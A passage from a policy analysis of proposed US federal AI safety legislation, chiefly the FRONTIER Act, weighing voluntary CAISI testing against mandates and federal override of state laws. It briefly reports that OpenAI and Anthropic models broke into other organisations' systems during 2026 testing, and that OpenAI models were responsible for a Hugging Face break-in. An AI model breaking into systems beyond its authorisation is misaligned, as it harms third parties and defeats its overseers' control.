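| After a bad result | Referral to prosecutors; fines up to $1 million a day | Corrective action, similar fines and, in an emergency, an order to stop |
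| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to committee |

The FRONTIER Act also has a middle tier, for frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must publish a framework that covers how they protect their weights, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Counting spending brings in companies that are not large developers under California's SB 53, such as a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

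The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Theft of model weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Under the verifiers' standard, a model has "acceptable" protection if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore carry more risk than a less useful one and still satisfy the verifier, even though thieves would want it more. The bill sets no minimum level of protection for weights and prescribes no attack test, though the Under Secretary could add requirements by regulation.

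Developers would still choose their verifier, but the FRONTIER Act has some protection against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence and order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" its findings, a check that resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require random reassessments or assign verifiers to developers. It also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be thorough.

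If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days. It could be challenged in court, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way. If this had been law in June, the government could not have cited an imminent catastrophe to justify export controls on Mythos and Fable, though it might still have imposed them by citing another reason, such as competition with China.

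These proposals face strong resistance. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Trump also opposes the proposals, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The case for voluntary testing

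Cooperation can give testers access that a company would resist if the results could be used to fine it. CAISI receives models with their safeguards removed, and its staff can discuss a flaw with the engineers who will fix it. A legal right of access would not necessarily end this cooperation, since banks work closely with their regulators on compulsory attack tests. But those regulators have had years to build expertise and trust, which a new AI regulator would lack at first.

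Some of the expertise needed for testing is secret, such as the NSA's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into computers. Publishing the NSA's benchmarks could help attackers as well as developers. This justifies hiding the test questions, but it is a poor reason to hide who takes part, what kinds of danger the tests cover and what happens after a failure. The Bank of England, for example, publishes a yearly summary of the weaknesses found in its simulated attacks on banks, without naming the banks.

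The industry's main fear is that mandatory testing would turn into a licensing queue. If a company released a major model every three months and could not do other work during a review, it would spend a third of its time waiting under a 30-day review and all of it under a 90-day one. Understaffed reviewers could make the wait longer. BGR reports a related fear that a voluntary system will later become compulsory. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids a queue because developers can release models without prior approval, but a verifier may therefore discover a weakness only after the public has the model.

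Trump's concern about China is harder to assess. CAISI has found recent Chinese models well behind the leading US ones, which suggests that a month's delay would not erase the US lead, but the gap could narrow, and a delay would apply to every major release. Some security requirements would help the United States stay ahead, because a lead is less useful if a rival can steal the model weights.

Trump also argued in September that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models. But the agreement he had just signed relies on outside auditors, and CAISI, an outside body, found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that its developer had missed.

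### The case for mandates

A company can leave a voluntary testing scheme when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be when testing matters most. Suppose CAISI finds a serious weakness in a model a week before its planned launch, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer can launch anyway, and the public may never hear about the finding. A law could leave the release decision to the developer but still require it to report the finding and how it responded.

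Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. That argument is most persuasive for attacks on outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The public seems to share the concern. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

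Secret rules also make it harder for other companies to improve. Fortune reported that in August, developers of models that anyone can download were unsure whether they could submit them for testing. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". These developers cannot learn from good tests if the rules are secret, and bad tests would give the approved models an advantage they have not earned.

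The weak point of mandates is the threshold for coverage. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. A model trained with half of 10²⁶ calculations in 2028 might be more dangerous than any that the bill covers now, and the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to it without a new act of Congress.

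### Overriding state laws

Companies argue that complying with different laws in each state wastes effort they could spend on security. The duplication is small so far for frontier developers, because the California and New York laws are similar. A federal regulator could also use classified information and hire specialists that most states cannot afford.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Unlike the House proposals, that ban offered no federal protection in exchange. The Great American draft would override for three years every state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date but covers fewer subjects: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, all related to catastrophic risk. It is aimed at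 the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

States would keep some powers under the FRONTIER Act. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations. Laws that apply to every business would remain in force, including those behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Illinois might keep its requirement to protect model weights from theft, because that is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, but the state would lose its yearly audit, the main way to check that protection.

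The FRONTIER Act sets no delayed start for its override of state rules, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and the government six months to set up its system for receiving incident reports. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its rules before the federal ones begin. The override also protects every AI developer, while the federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ calculations. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, a state could not require its developer to disclose or audit that risk, and the federal act would not either. Congress could fix both problems by delaying the override until the federal duties start and limiting it to the companies those duties cover.

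### Do voluntary tests raise the baseline?

The ChatGPT Agent repair is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product whose developer takes part. The repair also helped customers who had never heard of CAISI, because OpenAI fixed a shared service. Many small companies build on models from a few developers, so agreements with five of those developers could protect a large part of the market.

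But the security baseline also depends on systems outside these agreements. Five companies had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May. Meta and Nvidia were not among them but joined the September pact, while Microsoft had a testing agreement but was not one of the pact's six signers. Developers are not required to join either. Few of the smallest firms in Britain have joined its Cyber Essentials scheme, which is a discouraging precedent for voluntary participation.

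Voluntary testing has not guaranteed good security. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements since 2024, yet both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Testing may still have prevented other incidents, and these ones happened during the companies' own tests rather than in a product that CAISI had cleared.

Without waiting for Congress, CAISI could measure how the voluntary scheme affects baseline security, because it can test products without their developers' agreement, as it has done with Chinese models. Each year, it could run the same set of new attacks on products from companies inside and outside the scheme. As more companies joined, the results would show whether their products improved faster after joining, and whether the weakest products on the market improved at all.
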